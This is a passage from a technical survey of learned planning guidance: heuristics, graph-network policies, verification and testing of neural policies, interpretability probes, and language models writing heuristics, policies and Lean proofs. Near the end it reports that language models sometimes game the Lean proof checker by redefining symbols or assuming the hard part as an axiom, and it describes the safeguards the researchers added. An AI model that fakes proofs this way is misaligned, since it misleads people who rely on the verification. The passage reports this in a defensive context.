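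Completeness is guaranteed only if the planner has enough time and memory and never discards a state because of its heuristic estimate. Some heuristics can return infinity to mark a state as unsolvable. If a planner discards states because a learned heuristic marks them this way, it is using the heuristic as a pruning rule. The guarantee of a shortest plan is easier to lose, because A\* needs a heuristic that never overestimates, and ordinary training does not ensure this.

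A policy run without search has no list of postponed options to return to from a dead end. If it acts directly in the world, it also takes its first action before there is a finished plan to check. Developers can run the policy in the domain model first, where a run that reaches the goal is a valid plan. But a failed run doesn't show whether a solution exists. Stopping the policy from revisiting states prevents loops but not dead ends.

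### When a nearly perfect heuristic is not enough

Helmert and Röger (2007), in *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, show that better training does not guarantee a fast search when the planner has to find a shortest plan. They consider a heuristic that equals the true distance minus a small constant *c*, or zero where that would be negative, and count the states that A\* must expand to rule out every shorter plan.

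In the Gripper domain, a robot with two arms carries *n* balls from one room to another. The number of reachable states is

*S*ₙ = 2 · (2ⁿ + 2*n* · 2ⁿ⁻¹ + *n*(*n* − 1) · 2ⁿ⁻²)

If *n* is even and the heuristic is off by 1, A\* must expand at least *S*ₙ/2 − 3 of the *S*ₙ states. With 10 balls, the shortest plan has 29 steps and A\* expands at least 34,301 of the 68,608 states. With 16 balls, it expands more than five million. If the heuristic is off by 3, A\* does almost no better than a blind search that remembers visited states.

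This happens because the balls can move in any order. Almost every way of dividing them between the rooms lies on some shortest plan or very close to one, and a heuristic with even a small error cannot rule these states out. The blocks world has the same problem. To move one block from the top of a 14-block tower to the bottom, A\* using a heuristic with an error of 1 has to expand 2,605,384 states.

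The result applies to A\* and similar searches for shortest plans, but not to planners that accept any plan. FF, one such planner, solves the whole set of Gripper test problems in milliseconds. For optimal planning, Helmert and Röger recommend changing other parts of the search, for example by treating interchangeable balls as equivalent.

### Learning from the planner's own searches

Supervised training needs solved problems, but *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner, 2026) describes a system, GSP, that starts without any. GSP runs weighted A\* with an untrained graph network, learns from what the search encounters, and uses the improved network in the next search. The network scores actions, not just states. Each applicable action gets its own node in the graph, and the score *Q*(*s*,*a*) estimates the negative of the number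 of steps to the goal if the planner takes action *a* in state *s*.

The basic training target is −1 plus the best score in the next state. If the search has found a plan, the target is at least the score that plan achieved. For example, if the best score in the next state is −9 but the search reached the goal in 7 steps from this point, the target is −7 instead of −10. Actions that lead to a state with no applicable actions get a fixed penalty.

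Aichmüller and colleagues trained on 70 problems per domain for 12 hours and tested on 90 much larger ones, from the same competition that Chen and colleagues used. They ran the trained network in two ways, as a policy that always takes the highest-scoring action and as the guide for a weighted A\* search. These are the shares of test problems solved in eight of the ten domains:

| Domain | Largest problem, training / test | GSP policy | GSP with search | Linear features | LAMA |
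|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 / 488 objects | 100% | 79% | 73% | 61% |
| Spanner | 28 / 833 objects | 100% | 27% | 71% | 33% |
| Miconic | 21 / 681 objects | 100% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Transport | 34 / 453 objects | 73% | 57% | 56% | 77% |
| Childsnack | 51 / 1,326 objects | 41% | 29% | 52% | 40% |
| Satellite | 27 / 596 objects | 61% | 33% | 57% | 100% |
| Rovers | 28 / 596 objects | 24% | 11% | 50% | 79% |
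| Sokoban | 11×11 / 99×99 grid | 14% | 32% | 37% | 44% |

The linear figures come from Chen's study. They reflect the best settings for each domain but a limit of one minute per problem, while GSP had up to an hour. Averaged over all ten domains, the GSP policy and LAMA each solved about 62% of problems.

In blocks world, a network trained on fewer than 30 blocks solved a problem with 488 blocks without backtracking. Results were much worse in Rovers and Satellite, which Aichmüller and colleagues attribute to the limits of the coloring procedure. They suspect that the network in Spanner benefited from picking up every spanner it passes, a crude strategy that works at any problem size.

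Search made the results worse in most domains despite the protections it offers, partly because it could expand at most 10,000 nodes and so was no longer guaranteed to find a solution when one existed. The largest Childsnack problem has 46,703,541 applicable actions in its first state alone. A policy also only has to rank the actions within one state correctly, while weighted A\* compares scores from distant parts of the search. On larger problems, the ranking remained more reliable than the scale of the scores.

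Search helped on puzzles of the same size as those in training. The policy solved 681 of 1,000 small Sokoban puzzles, while weighted A\* solved all 1,000, averaging 207 expansions. On the 24-tile sliding puzzle, earlier systems that raised their search budget after each failure solved all 1,000 test problems. GSP never found a solution during training, so it had no successes to learn from and solved none of the test problems. HAMLET failed in Depots for a similar reason.

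Aichmüller and colleagues also trained a version of AlphaZero with the same type of network. It solved 73% of the Spanner problems but none in six of the ten domains. They believe its search is poorly suited to problems with a single distant goal, although they do not rule out better results with more simulations.

All these networks work only in the domain they were trained on. *GADAR* (Mangannavar, Dugar and Tadepalli, 2026) adds the domain model to the input graph and describes each predicate by the actions that need, add or delete it instead of by its name. A policy trained on seven domains solved 58.3% of their test problems, about as many as separate policies for each domain. In domains left out of training, it solved 22.6%, compared with 3.3% for random choices. Because the policy ignores names, renaming a predicate never changes its decisions. Ignoring names may also explain the weak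 results in logistics, where the actions for trucks and planes have nearly the same structure but play different roles.

### Sutton's argument and the replies

Reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton argued in the 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that use more computation eventually outperform methods built on human knowledge. Nielsen summarizes the winning methods as search and learning. Researchers build in what they know because it helps in the short term, but as computation becomes cheaper, the built-in knowledge makes it harder to benefit from the extra computation. Sutton accepts that the two approaches need not conflict but thinks they do in practice, partly because time spent on one is not spent on the other. The chess program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, and AlphaZero later reached a higher level without training on human games.

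The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered within days in *A Better Lesson* (2019), objecting that successful learning systems still contain a lot of human design. For example, people design image networks to recognize an object wherever it appears in the picture. The planning systems also contain human design. People gave AlphaZero the rules of its games, gave GSP a complete domain model, and designed the graphs so that the names of the blocks make no difference.

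A further reply is that planners with written rules have kept their advantage where people understand the domain's structure. About 25 years ago, TALplanner solved a problem with roughly ten times as many blocks as GSP's largest test, though the comparison is inexact because the problems and machines differed. The written blocks-world policy also has a proof that holds for any number of blocks. GSP's perfect score covers 90 problems, and guaranteeing success on others would require a way to verify the network itself. LAMA's lead in Satellite and Rovers supports this reply less strongly, because LAMA uses general heuristics rather than rules written for those domains.

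Sutton's case is much stronger for Go or Sokoban, where nobody has found a short set of rules that plays well or solves every puzzle. Learned guidance has also improved quickly in planning. It first overtook FF's heuristic in 2024, and GSP's policy matched LAMA's average in 2026. Written rules are still hard to beat in domains like the blocks world, but those are simple enough for a person to solve in a few lines.

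## Checking guidance that is stored in network weights

Nobody can tell from reading GSP's weights whether its policy would solve a new blocks-world problem, but researchers can examine a trained network in other ways. They can prove that it never reaches a certain kind of state, search for situations it handles badly, copy its behavior into a form people can read, or look for a plan in its activations. They can't answer all four audit questions with any one of these methods.

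### Proving that a policy avoids unsafe states

The simplest proofs concern a single decision. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) gives the example of a robot that must never choose to move forward when an obstacle is directly ahead, even if its sensor readings are slightly off. The auditor defines a set of inputs (every reading the robot might get in that situation) and a set of forbidden outputs. A solver then looks for an input in the set that produces a forbidden output. If it proves that none exists, the network is safe for the whole set, including inputs that no tester would have tried.

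This kind of verification is the most mature, according to the survey, but it does not check what happens after the decision. The auditor has to know beforehand which action is dangerous in which state, and a network can pass every check and still reach a state where all its options are bad.

*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) introduced a method that checks whole sequences of decisions. The auditor supplies the network, the domain model, and conditions that describe the possible start states and the unsafe states. The method then groups states according to which of a set of statements, called predicates, are true in them. "x is at least 8" is one such predicate. One group leads to another if the network's chosen action leads from at least one state in the first group to a state in the second. Every path the network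 can take therefore appears as a path between groups, usually along with some that it cannot take. If no path leads from a group containing a start state to a group containing an unsafe state, the network cannot reach an unsafe state from any of the start states.

Suppose a robot moves along a line with positions 0 to 9, starts at 0, 1 or 2, and must never reach 9. Its network chooses "right" at positions 0 to 5, "left" at 6 and 7, and "right" at 8. With the single predicate "x ≥ 9", there are two groups, 0–8 and 9. The first group leads to the second because the network moves right from 8, so the method finds a one-step path to the unsafe state. This is a false alarm, because the robot cannot reach 9 in one step from any start position. The method then works out what must be true one step before reaching 9 and adds it as a predicate, "x ≥ 8". The groups are now 0–7, 8 and 9. The robot can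 get from the first group to the second only by moving right from 7, where the network chooses left, so the policy is safe. A check of single decisions might have rejected this network for choosing "right" at 8, a position the robot never reaches.

In 2022 people still had to choose the predicates. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) automated this step in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, using the kind of loop shown in the example. Their method also handles another kind of false alarm, in which the actions on a path would really lead to an unsafe state, but the network would choose a different action somewhere along the way. It then adds predicates that separate the state where the network chooses a different action from one where it chooses the action on the path. They prove that the loop always ends with either a proof of safety or a real path to an unsafe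 state.

It may take a long time to end. They tried the method on 27 small networks, each with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons, for blocks-world, sliding-tile and transport problems. With a limit of 12 hours per network, it proved 14 safe, found an unsafe path for 6 and left 7 undecided. The general-purpose verification tool nuXmv proved none of them safe, though it sometimes found unsafe paths faster. These are the times for one set of blocks-world policies, where a state is unsafe if too many blocks are on the table:

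| Problem | 16 neurons per layer | 32 neurons per layer | 64 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 9 seconds | 13 seconds | 82 seconds |
| 6 blocks | 4 minutes | 5 minutes | 1.6 hours |
| 8 blocks | 8.1 hours | undecided | undecided |

The number of states and the network both contribute to this growth. Each neuron in these networks outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so the solver has to consider two cases per neuron. Two layers of 64 neurons give up to 2¹²⁸ combinations of cases. GSP's largest test problem was far bigger than any of these problems, and this tool does not support graph networks like GSP's.

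A proof of this kind also covers only the stated start condition, unsafe condition and domain model. It does not show that the policy achieves its goal. For example, a robot that never moves can be safe without completing any task. As *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out, the method needs access to the network's internals and a formal model of the problem, so an outside auditor who can only query the network cannot use it.

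In the 2023 experiments, the proof also had to hold even if an action that might fail did so every time. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the method to decide whether the probability of reaching an unsafe state stays below a chosen limit. This is more useful where no policy can avoid all risk.

Verification addresses only one of the four audit questions, whether anyone can prove a property of the guidance. In the robot example, the proof depends on the fact that the network chooses left at 7, but it doesn't explain why the network does so.

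### Testing for failures the policy could have avoided

Testing can handle larger networks because the tester only has to run them. The hard part is interpreting a failure, since the policy may be at fault or the problem may have no solution. *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, 2022) therefore counts a state as a bug only if some other policy would do better from there. Let *V*^π(*s*) be the cost of the policy's plan from state *s*, or infinity if it fails, and let *V*\*(*s*) be the lowest cost that any policy could achieve. Then *s* is a bug exactly when *V*^π(*s*) is greater than *V*\*(*s*). Bugs therefore include states from which the policy's plan works but has a higher cost than necessary.

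The tester supplies the policy and the domain model. A program collects test states by taking random walks, biased toward states from which the policy needs many steps, and runs the policy from each one. Deciding whether a failure is a bug can be as hard as planning, and people often train policies because planning is too slow. The program therefore relies on test oracles, which are checks that can confirm some bugs but not all. One oracle applies when every action can be undone. A random walk from a solvable state then always ends in a solvable state, because the agent could go back, so every failure is a bug.

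Steinmetz and colleagues tested ASNets, neural networks whose layers mirror the actions and facts of a planning domain. For three domains with dead ends, they also wrote an exact test of whether a state can be solved. The figures below are averages per problem:

| Domain | Test states | Solved by the policy | Failures that were the policy's fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 145 | 28 | 100% |
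| Floortile | 186 | 1.5 | 5% |
| Matching Blocksworld | 139 | 8 | 1% |
| Spanner | 143 | 3 | 0% |

The Spanner policy failed from about 140 of 143 states, but this failure rate is misleading because none of the states where it failed had a solution. The agent in Spanner cannot turn back, so a random walk that passes too many spanners makes the problem impossible. The Blocksworld policy solved far more of its test states, but all of its failures were due to the policy itself.

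The results also depend on how the program chooses its test states. In Blocksworld, 64% of the test states were failures of this kind when the walks favored difficult states, compared with 8.5% when the walks did not. The bug rate from such a test therefore does not estimate how often the policy will fail in use.

Other oracles compare the same policy's performance from different states. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023) looks for pairs of states in which one is known to be easier. If the policy does worse from the easier state, that state is a bug, and showing this doesn't require finding an optimal plan. *Gimitest* (2026) applies this idea to a policy that balances a pole on a moving cart. It found over 100 cases in which the policy succeeded from one starting position but failed from an easier one.

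Training also produces many intermediate versions of a policy, and Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann (2026), in *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing*, use 20 of them as a further check. If an alternative version reaches the goal where the tested one fails, the failure was avoidable. They combined this check with the earlier oracles and tested ASNets in ten domains. The policies failed from 11,727 test states, and the combined oracles confirmed about 5,400 of these as bugs:

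| Domain | Failures | Confirmed as bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 65 | 100% |
| Transport | 282 | 99% |
| Rovers | 1,956 | 99% |
| Blocksworld | 675 | 75% |
| Sokoban | 3,076 | 73% |
| Floortile | 2,569 | 10% |
| Spanner | 611 | 5% |
| Childsnack | 2,493 | 3% |
| Ferry, Miconic | 0 | – |

The remaining failures may or may not be bugs. In Blocksworld every action can be undone, so all 675 failures must be bugs in the policy, and the oracles missed a quarter of them. The low figures for Childsnack, Floortile and Spanner are harder to interpret because these domains have dead ends, so many of the failures may have been unavoidable.

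Knowing that a state is a bug does not show which decision was wrong. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, give the example of a car that accelerates toward a wall. By the definition above, the state in which the car turned a corner 27 steps earlier is also a bug, since a better policy could have avoided the crash from there. To find the wrong decision, they call a state safe if some policy can guarantee to avoid failure from it, whatever the random outcomes. A fault is a decision in a safe state that can lead to an unsafe one. If something hits the car and no policy could have prevented it, there is no fault.

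Their program first searches for a run that ends in failure, steering chance events toward bad outcomes. It then works backward along the run, deciding whether each state was safe. The best version found at least one fault in 86% of the failed runs, and almost always exactly one. The program can also check for a safe alternative that departs from the policy at most once in any run, in which case an engineer could fix the problem by changing a single decision. For a considerable share of the bugs, no such alternative exists.

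Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, improved the step that decides whether a state is safe. They showed that the earlier algorithm can take time exponential in the number of states, and replaced it with one whose running time is polynomial. The new algorithm starts from a candidate policy and changes it only where it encounters unsafe states. It decided almost all test cases within a second, on problems with up to 80 integer variables. It can be this fast because it analyzes only the domain, starting from one state, whereas a verifier has to check how the network responds to every state in a group.

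Testing can refute a claim about a policy but cannot prove one. Jain and colleagues ran each of their search methods 1,000 times on every blocks-world policy and found no failures, but one may still exist. Fault analysis can trace a failure to a bad decision but not to the weights that produced it. An engineer can retrain the network on the faults but then has to test it again, since retraining may change other decisions.

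### Copying a network into a decision tree

Another approach is to train a readable model to imitate the network. VIPER, which Bastani and colleagues introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), produces a decision tree. Each question in the tree compares one input variable with a cutoff, and the answers lead to an action. VIPER needs the trained network, an environment to run it in and an estimate *Q*(*s*,*a*) of how well things will go after action *a* in state *s*. It repeats four steps:

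1. Run the latest tree and record the states it reaches. In the first round, the network itself takes the tree's place.
2. Label each state with the action the network would choose there.
3. Add these examples to the earlier ones and draw a sample, in which states where a mistake would be costly appear more often.
4. Train a new tree on the sample.

VIPER runs the tree in the first step because the tree will make mistakes that the network would not. If the tree learned only from the network's own runs, it would have no examples of how to recover from them. At the end, VIPER keeps the best of its trees.

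The sampling weight in the third step is *V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*,*a*), the value of following the network minus the value of the worst available action. For example, if these values are 10 and −90 near a cliff but 10 and 9 on open ground, the weights are 100 and 1, so a tree of limited size will lose accuracy on open ground first. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends the method to several agents acting together.

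A decision tree is much easier to verify than a network. Each path from the top of the tree to an action is a list of simple comparisons, so a solver has 1,000 cases to consider for a tree with 1,000 leaves, whereas it could have up to 2¹²⁸ for a network with 128 neurons.

A proof about the tree does not carry over to the network, because the two may disagree. If engineers deploy the tree, the proof applies, but the system may perform worse than the network did. If they deploy the network, the tree only approximates it and may be wrong in the state an auditor cares about. VIPER's weights reduce this risk in states where a mistake is estimated to be serious. However, these estimates normally come from the same training as the policy. If they wrongly rate a dangerous state as harmless, VIPER will give that state little weight, and the tree may be least accurate there.

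Not every tree is readable, either. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a person can always look up the rules behind one of VIPER's decisions but cannot work through a deep tree unaided. Some of this size is unnecessary. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees are much smaller than those of an earlier imitation method but do not achieve the best possible balance between size and performance.

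A small decision tree does well on all four audit questions. An auditor can read it, prove properties of it and trace any decision to a list of comparisons. An engineer who changes the action at one leaf knows exactly which states the edit affects. But these answers are about the tree, and they apply to the original network only as far as the tree imitates it accurately.

*An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the network as a guide to build a simpler program that must be safe but need not imitate the network closely or be as effective. After verifying the program, it runs the two side by side. The network normally makes the decisions, but the program takes over whenever the next action would leave the region that the proof covers, so disagreement between the two does not threaten safety. However, the guarantee comes entirely from the program,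 and an auditor learns little about the network from it.

### Reading and editing plans inside a network

The methods so far examine which action a network chooses. Interpretability researchers also study its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input. If these contain a plan, an auditor might be able to predict the network's actions several steps ahead.

Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The agent is a recurrent network, which carries activations from one step to the next. It learned by trial and error and has no separate planner or domain model.

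The researchers' main tool is the linear probe, a simple model trained to predict one piece of information from the activations. For each square of the board, the network has a list of activations *h*. The researchers record which direction the agent later steps onto that square from, or that it never does. They fit a list of weights *w* for each possible answer, so that the score *w*·*h* is highest for the correct one. If the probe also works on new puzzles, they can use it to mark the agent's intended route on the board before the agent moves. The probe has to be simple because a powerful one might work out the route itself from the layout of the puzzle.

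A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. To find out whether the agent uses it, the researchers edit the activations and check whether the agent's behaviour changes. Suppose the activation vector *h* is (2, −1), and the probe's weights are (0.5, 0) for "up" and (0, 1) for "left". The scores are 1 for "up" and −1 for "left", so the probe predicts "up". Adding three times the "left" weights changes *h* to (2, 2), which raises the score for "left" to 2 and leaves "up" at 1, so the probe now predicts "left". If the agent then takes the new route, the activations were helping to control its moves. Bush and colleagues found that the agent's internal plans influence its actions in this way.

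Chess provides similar evidence from a much stronger player. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural chess engine. The network computes a separate list of activations for each square. In positions with a single best line of play, a simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead from these activations with 92% accuracy.

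They also tested whether the network uses this information by altering the activations on one square at a time and measuring the effect on its choice of move. The effect was unusually large for squares involved in future moves of the best line. Parts of the network that pass information between squares carried it from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones, as they would if the network used later moves to choose its current one.

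Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead, so the 92% does not describe ordinary positions. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that look-ahead varies greatly between positions. In some positions the network processes information about the board up to seven moves ahead, and it considers more than one line of play.

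Probing with intervention comes closer than the other methods described here to tracing a network's decision to the guidance that caused it. But a probe finds only what the researcher thought to look for, and it may miss information that the network stores in a form the probe cannot read. Unlike editing a rule, changing the activations redirects the agent only in one situation. It leaves the weights as they were, so the network will form the same plan the next time.

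Even when a plan is correctly identified, the network may not follow it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the chess analyses on "forgotten" puzzles to test whether look-ahead fails there or works normally and is then overridden. It concludes that learned priors, the network's general tendencies to favor certain moves, can override look-ahead. An auditor who finds the winning line in the activations therefore can't assume that the network will play it.

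## Language models that write control rules as code

A language model can take a domain model and a few small problems and write a heuristic, a policy or a complete solution method as code. The language model's weights are no easier to inspect than GSP's, but the planner runs the code without them, so an auditor can examine the code alone. How sure the auditor can be of the code depends on how it was checked. Test runs on sample problems give the weakest assurance, and a proof that covers every problem in the domain gives the strongest.

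### The best of 25 heuristics

In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) use language models to write heuristics in Python. Their prompt contains the domain model, the smallest and largest training problems, sample heuristics for two other domains, parts of the planner's code and a checklist of common mistakes. They send the same prompt 25 times and get 25 different programs, because the model's output is partly random. They test each program by using it to guide a greedy best-first search on 99 training problems, and keep the one that solves the most.

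They tested the method in eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, with 90 larger problems in each. The best language model was DeepSeek R1:

| Heuristic | Planner | Solved, out of 720 |
|---|---|---|
| none | Pyperplan (Python) | 120 |
| FF | Pyperplan (Python) | 243 |
| written by DeepSeek R1 | Pyperplan (Python) | 373 |
| FF | Fast Downward (C++) | 295 |
| best standard heuristic | Fast Downward (C++) | 324 |
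| learned linear model over graph features | Fast Downward (C++) | 371 |

Pyperplan is a teaching tool and much slower than Fast Downward, which put the model-written heuristics at a large speed disadvantage. The model-written heuristics did badly in Floortile, where they solved 4 problems and FF's heuristic solved 10. The experiments cost about $7 in total.

As with other learned heuristics, the plans are valid, but the heuristic comes with no guarantee beyond its training score. R1's blocks-world program has a weakness that such a score can miss. For each block that the goal places somewhere else, the program counts the blocks above it, adds one and doubles the result. If the hand holds a block that the goal places, that block adds 1. In the three-block problem with C on A, block A contributes 4 and B contributes 2, and the total of 6 is correct. When the hand lifts C, the estimate drops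 to 4. The necessary next step is to put C on the table, but this leaves the estimate at 4, because the goal doesn't say where C belongs and the program doesn't count C. Greedy best-first search gets past this point because it keeps other states on its open list. A search that moves only to states with lower estimates would stop with C in the hand.

### Counterexamples instead of scores

In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026), the same three researchers, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp, used this kind of failure as feedback. The language model has to write a heuristic that is "direct". A heuristic is direct if a planner that begins at the start state and takes only steps that lower the estimate always has another such step available until it reaches a goal, and no such step leads to a dead end. Hill climbing, which keeps no open list and moves to a better state each time,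 then always reaches the goal.

A checking program explores these states on the training problems and stops at the first violation. For R1's blocks-world heuristic, it would return the state in which the hand holds C, its estimate of 4, and the estimates of the three states that can follow it (4, 6 and 6). The language model gets this counterexample, along with its earlier attempts, and writes a new version. This is an instance of counterexample-guided synthesis.

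A counterexample contains much more information than a score. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the loop needed an average of 3.4 programs per run instead of 25. Evaluating the programs took about 11 minutes per domain, compared with 206 hours of processor time for the earlier method. Sokoban and Floortile were the hardest domains, requiring an average of 9 and 8 programs. The final heuristics passed the check on every training problem and were direct on nearly all of the much larger test problems.

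Passing the check is not a proof, even on the training problems. The number of improving paths can be exponential, so Pereira and colleagues stop each check after 30 seconds and accept the heuristic if they have found no counterexample.

### Rules that mark where search is needed

The policies that Drexler and colleagues published in October 2026 come with a property that a program can prove for every problem in the domain. Like the sketches described earlier, they consist of rules about features. They also use two devices from *On Policy Reuse* (2024):

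- A **register** stores an object so that later rules can refer to it. In a domain where a ferry carries cars, a register can hold the next car to move.
- A **mode** is the stage that the policy has reached, such as selecting a car, boarding it or crossing. Each rule applies in one mode and leads to another.

An ordinary rule can load an object into a register, carry out an action or make a specified change to the features. If the rule allows several outcomes, the goal must remain reachable from all of them, so that the planner can take any of them without having to backtrack.

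A choose rule also loads an object into a register, but only one of the candidates has to work. The planner tries them in turn and backtracks when one fails. Suppose the player in Sokoban can push either of two boxes, but pushing the first would leave that box stuck forever. An ordinary rule that allows both pushes is wrong, but a choose rule that allows both is correct because the planner can still try the second box. An auditor can therefore see from each rule's type whether the policy makes a decision or leaves it to search.

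A complete example is the learned policy for Peg Solitaire. The board has 33 holes. A peg jumps over a neighboring peg into an empty hole, the player removes the peg that was jumped over, and the aim is to finish with a single peg in a given hole. The policy has five rules:

| Rule | Mode | Condition | Effect | Next mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | more than two pegs left | choose a peg that can jump and store its position in register *s* | 2 |
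| 2 | 2 | none | choose a hole that it can jump to and store it in register *d* | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | more than two pegs left | jump from *s* to *d*, which lowers the number of pegs | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | none | end the move | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | two pegs left | jump into the hole that the goal requires | 5 |

If the game starts with 32 pegs, the first four rules run 30 times and leave two pegs, and the fifth rule makes the last jump. Most attempts don't get that far. If five pegs are left and none of them can jump, for example, rule 1 has no candidates, so the planner goes back to the latest choice that still has an untried candidate. The policy needs its two choose rules because a legal jump may leave an unsolvable position. To exclude every such jump in advance, a feature would have to determine whether a position is solvable.

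### Structural termination

The planner can't run these rules forever, because rule 3 lowers the number of pegs and no rule in the loop raises it. This argument extends the elimination test for sketches to modes and registers. The test depends only on how the rules change the features, not on what the features mean or which problem the planner is solving. A policy that passes is called structurally terminating, and it terminates on every problem, whatever sequence of choices the planner makes.

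Drexler and colleagues prove that structural termination also limits the length of a run. Suppose that the same mode and the same feature values occurred together twice in one run. The steps in between would form a loop. In any loop, the test guarantees that some rule changes a feature in a direction that no other rule in the loop reverses. That feature could not have returned to its old value, so no combination of mode and feature values can occur twice. The length of a run is therefore less than the number of combinations, which is at most

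*M* · 2^*b* · *p*(*n*)^*m*

Here *M* is the number of modes, *b* the number of true-or-false features, *m* the number of numerical features, and *p*(*n*) the largest number of values that a numerical feature can take in a problem with *n* objects. Since *p* is a polynomial, the limit is too.

The planner can therefore search depth-first and store only its current path. It does not need a list of visited states, which can grow exponentially in an ordinary search even with a nearly perfect heuristic. But this can be slow, because if a run involves up to *k* real choices with up to *B* candidates each, the planner may have to try on the order of *B*^*k* sequences.

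The limit on length also rules out some domains. The Towers of Hanoi with *d* disks takes at least 2^*d* − 1 moves, so no structurally terminating policy can solve every case. None can solve all of Sokoban either unless the complexity classes NP and PSPACE are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

### A generator and an adversary

Two language-model agents, both running GPT-6 Astra, produce the policies. Each receives the domain model, a description of the rule language and the source code of a program that generates random problems. The work proceeds in a loop:

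1. The generator writes a policy.
2. A program tests whether the policy is structurally terminating.
3. Another program runs the policy on the training problems. It then checks that every outcome of every ordinary rule leads to the goal, and that every choose rule has a candidate that does.
4. The adversary proposes settings for the problem generator that might expose a weakness, such as more boxes or a different layout. An ordinary planner confirms that the resulting problems have solutions.

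When a check fails, the generator receives the evidence, such as the sequence of states that led to a dead end, and revises the policy. The prompt also includes an instruction to leave as few real choices as possible. In Sokoban, a feature can recognize corners that are not goal squares, and the policy can exclude them from the candidates because a box in such a corner can never move again. This is a pruning rule and, like other pruning rules, it risks losing a solution.

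In domains that needed no choose rules, the generator's first policy usually passed all the checks, at a cost of $1.07 to $2.46. Freecell, Mprime, Snake and Sokoban took 11 to 20 attempts and cost $30 to $73 each.

Drexler and colleagues tested the policies on the 900 problems of the 2023 competition and on 990 problems from Autoscale, a collection with 33 domains in this test. Levitron is another general planner like LAMA:

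| Test set | Learned policies | LAMA | Levitron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 competition | 850 of 900 | 562 | 630 |
| Autoscale | 859 of 990 | 706 | 768 |

Policies without choose rules account for most of this lead. They solved all 810 problems in nine of the competition's domains and 676 of 690 in Autoscale, and all 14 failures were in a domain called Grid. Most solutions took less than a second. Where the policies had to search, the results were mixed:

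| Autoscale domain, 30 problems each | Learned policy | LAMA | Levitron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodworking | 30 | 14 | 16 |
| Mprime | 27 | 9 | 24 |
| Freecell | 10 | 28 | 29 |
| Termes | 6 | 22 | 20 |
| Sokoban | 3 | 22 | 27 |
| Nomystery | 1 | 10 | 22 |

The planner tries candidates in arbitrary order, whereas LAMA's heuristics put promising states first. The planner also does not record failed choices, so it may explore them again. A version that recorded them solved 10 problems in Termes and 5 in Nomystery, so repeated work explains only part of the gap.

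The proofs guarantee termination on every problem, but a run can terminate without solving the problem. The checking program proved success only for training problems, and sometimes not for all of them. In Childsnack, it finished the proof for 240 of the 360 training problems. The blocks-world policy solved all 90 competition problems, as GSP's network did. But the policy has only five rules, so a person could try to prove by hand that it also succeeds on new problems, as researchers did for some of the learned sketches.

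### General plans with a proof

A language model can also write the proof that a program solves every problem in a domain. *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* (2025) describes how a model writes a general plan, a Python program that takes any problem from a domain and returns a complete plan without search. These programs solved every test problem in 14 domains, and the researchers then worked out by hand that they would solve every other problem in those domains too. Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) automated that last step in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*.

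They use Lean, a programming language in which people can also state and prove theorems about programs. A small program, the kernel, checks each proof. The work has three steps. First, a conventional program translates the domain model into Lean. Then GPT-5.6 Sol writes a function, solve, which takes a starting state and a goal and returns a list of actions. Once this function works on six small problems, the model has to prove the following theorem:

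*For every starting state s and goal g that satisfy the domain constraints, each action in solve(s, g) is possible when its turn comes, and the last state satisfies g.*

In the Spanner domain, a man picks up spanners as he walks from a shed to a gate, where he tightens the nuts. Each spanner works only once, and he cannot walk back. The plan is to pick up every usable spanner at each stop and use a different one for each nut. This takes 99 lines in Lean.

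Stein and colleagues obtained a plan and a valid proof for 12 of 13 domains, taking 9 to 54 minutes each. For seven domains, the model wrote the proof in one piece and corrected it after error messages. For the other six, its reply was that the proof was too complex, so the researchers had it write a sketch first and then prove the steps one by one. This worked for five. The sixth, Transport, remained unproved, although its plan solved all the easy and medium competition problems and may well be complete.

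The result mainly measures the model's ability to write proofs, since the strategies came from the earlier Python work and the team had checked and revised them. The team also left out one domain where language models struggle to find a general plan and two where it is hard to specify which problems are solvable.

Language models sometimes get Lean to accept code that does not prove what it should. A model might redefine a symbol so that the theorem looks the same but is easier to prove, or assume the difficult part as an axiom. Stein and colleagues therefore reject code that changes how Lean reads later code, require the theorem to appear word for word, allow only Lean's standard axioms, and recheck the finished file from scratch.

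### Why the proof depends on people

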